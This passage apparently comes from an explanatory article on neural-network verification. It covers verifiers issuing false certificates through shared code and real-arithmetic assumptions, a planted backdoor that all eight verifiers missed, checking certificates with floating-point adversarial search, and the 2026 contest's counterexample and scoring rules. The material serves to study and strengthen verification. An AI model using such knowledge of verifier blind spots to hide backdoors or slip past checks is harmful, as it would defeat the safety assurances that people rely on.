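Where proofs are unavailable, a user can run two verifiers and accept only the certificates on which they agree. This adds the second tool's running time and leaves uncertified any input that only one tool can certify. It helps only if the tools make different mistakes. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on false certificates because both relied on the auto_LiRPA library, which SuperSimple, the basic tool from the 2026 contest, also uses. Even verifiers with no shared code may all assume real arithmetic,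 which is why all eight verifiers missed the same backdoor.

In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, a third verifier, PyRAT, issued no false certificates for the pooling networks. But it also certified none of the inputs without planted examples on those networks, so requiring its agreement would have left no certificates.

### Refuting a false certificate

Attacks remain useful after a verifier has issued a certificate, because a single valid adversarial example refutes it. Checking an example takes one forward pass, however the attacker found it. The attack should use the deployed software, hardware and precision, since an attack on a different implementation could miss errors caused by rounding. PGD alone may not find these errors. Jin and colleagues also had to search neighbouring floating-point numbers, because such tiny errors don't always follow the gradient.

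The annual verification contest also settles disagreements between tools by testing the reported counterexample. Before 2026, the organisers accepted inputs that exceeded the stated limits by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, since a property may hold for every input within the limits but fail for one just outside them.

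The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within the limits. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the same software, and the result decides what the counterexample counts for:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and overrules any tool that claimed a proof.
- If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but the result doesn't count against tools that claimed a proof.

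The fixed software makes the verdict reproducible, but a borderline example could still fail on another computer.

The contest's count of incorrect results includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false certificates. Agate, a new tool, had 955 incorrect results, partly because a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it submitted.

The count of proofs can also mislead. SobolBox, another entrant, searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and reports that a property holds if the range of outputs it has seen contains no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers still credited it with 204 proofs in 2026 and recorded only two incorrect results. All 204 verdicts may be true, but SobolBox did not prove them. The organisers plan to explore scoring against known answers where they exist, and eventually want to require a checkable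 proof whenever a tool claims that a property holds.
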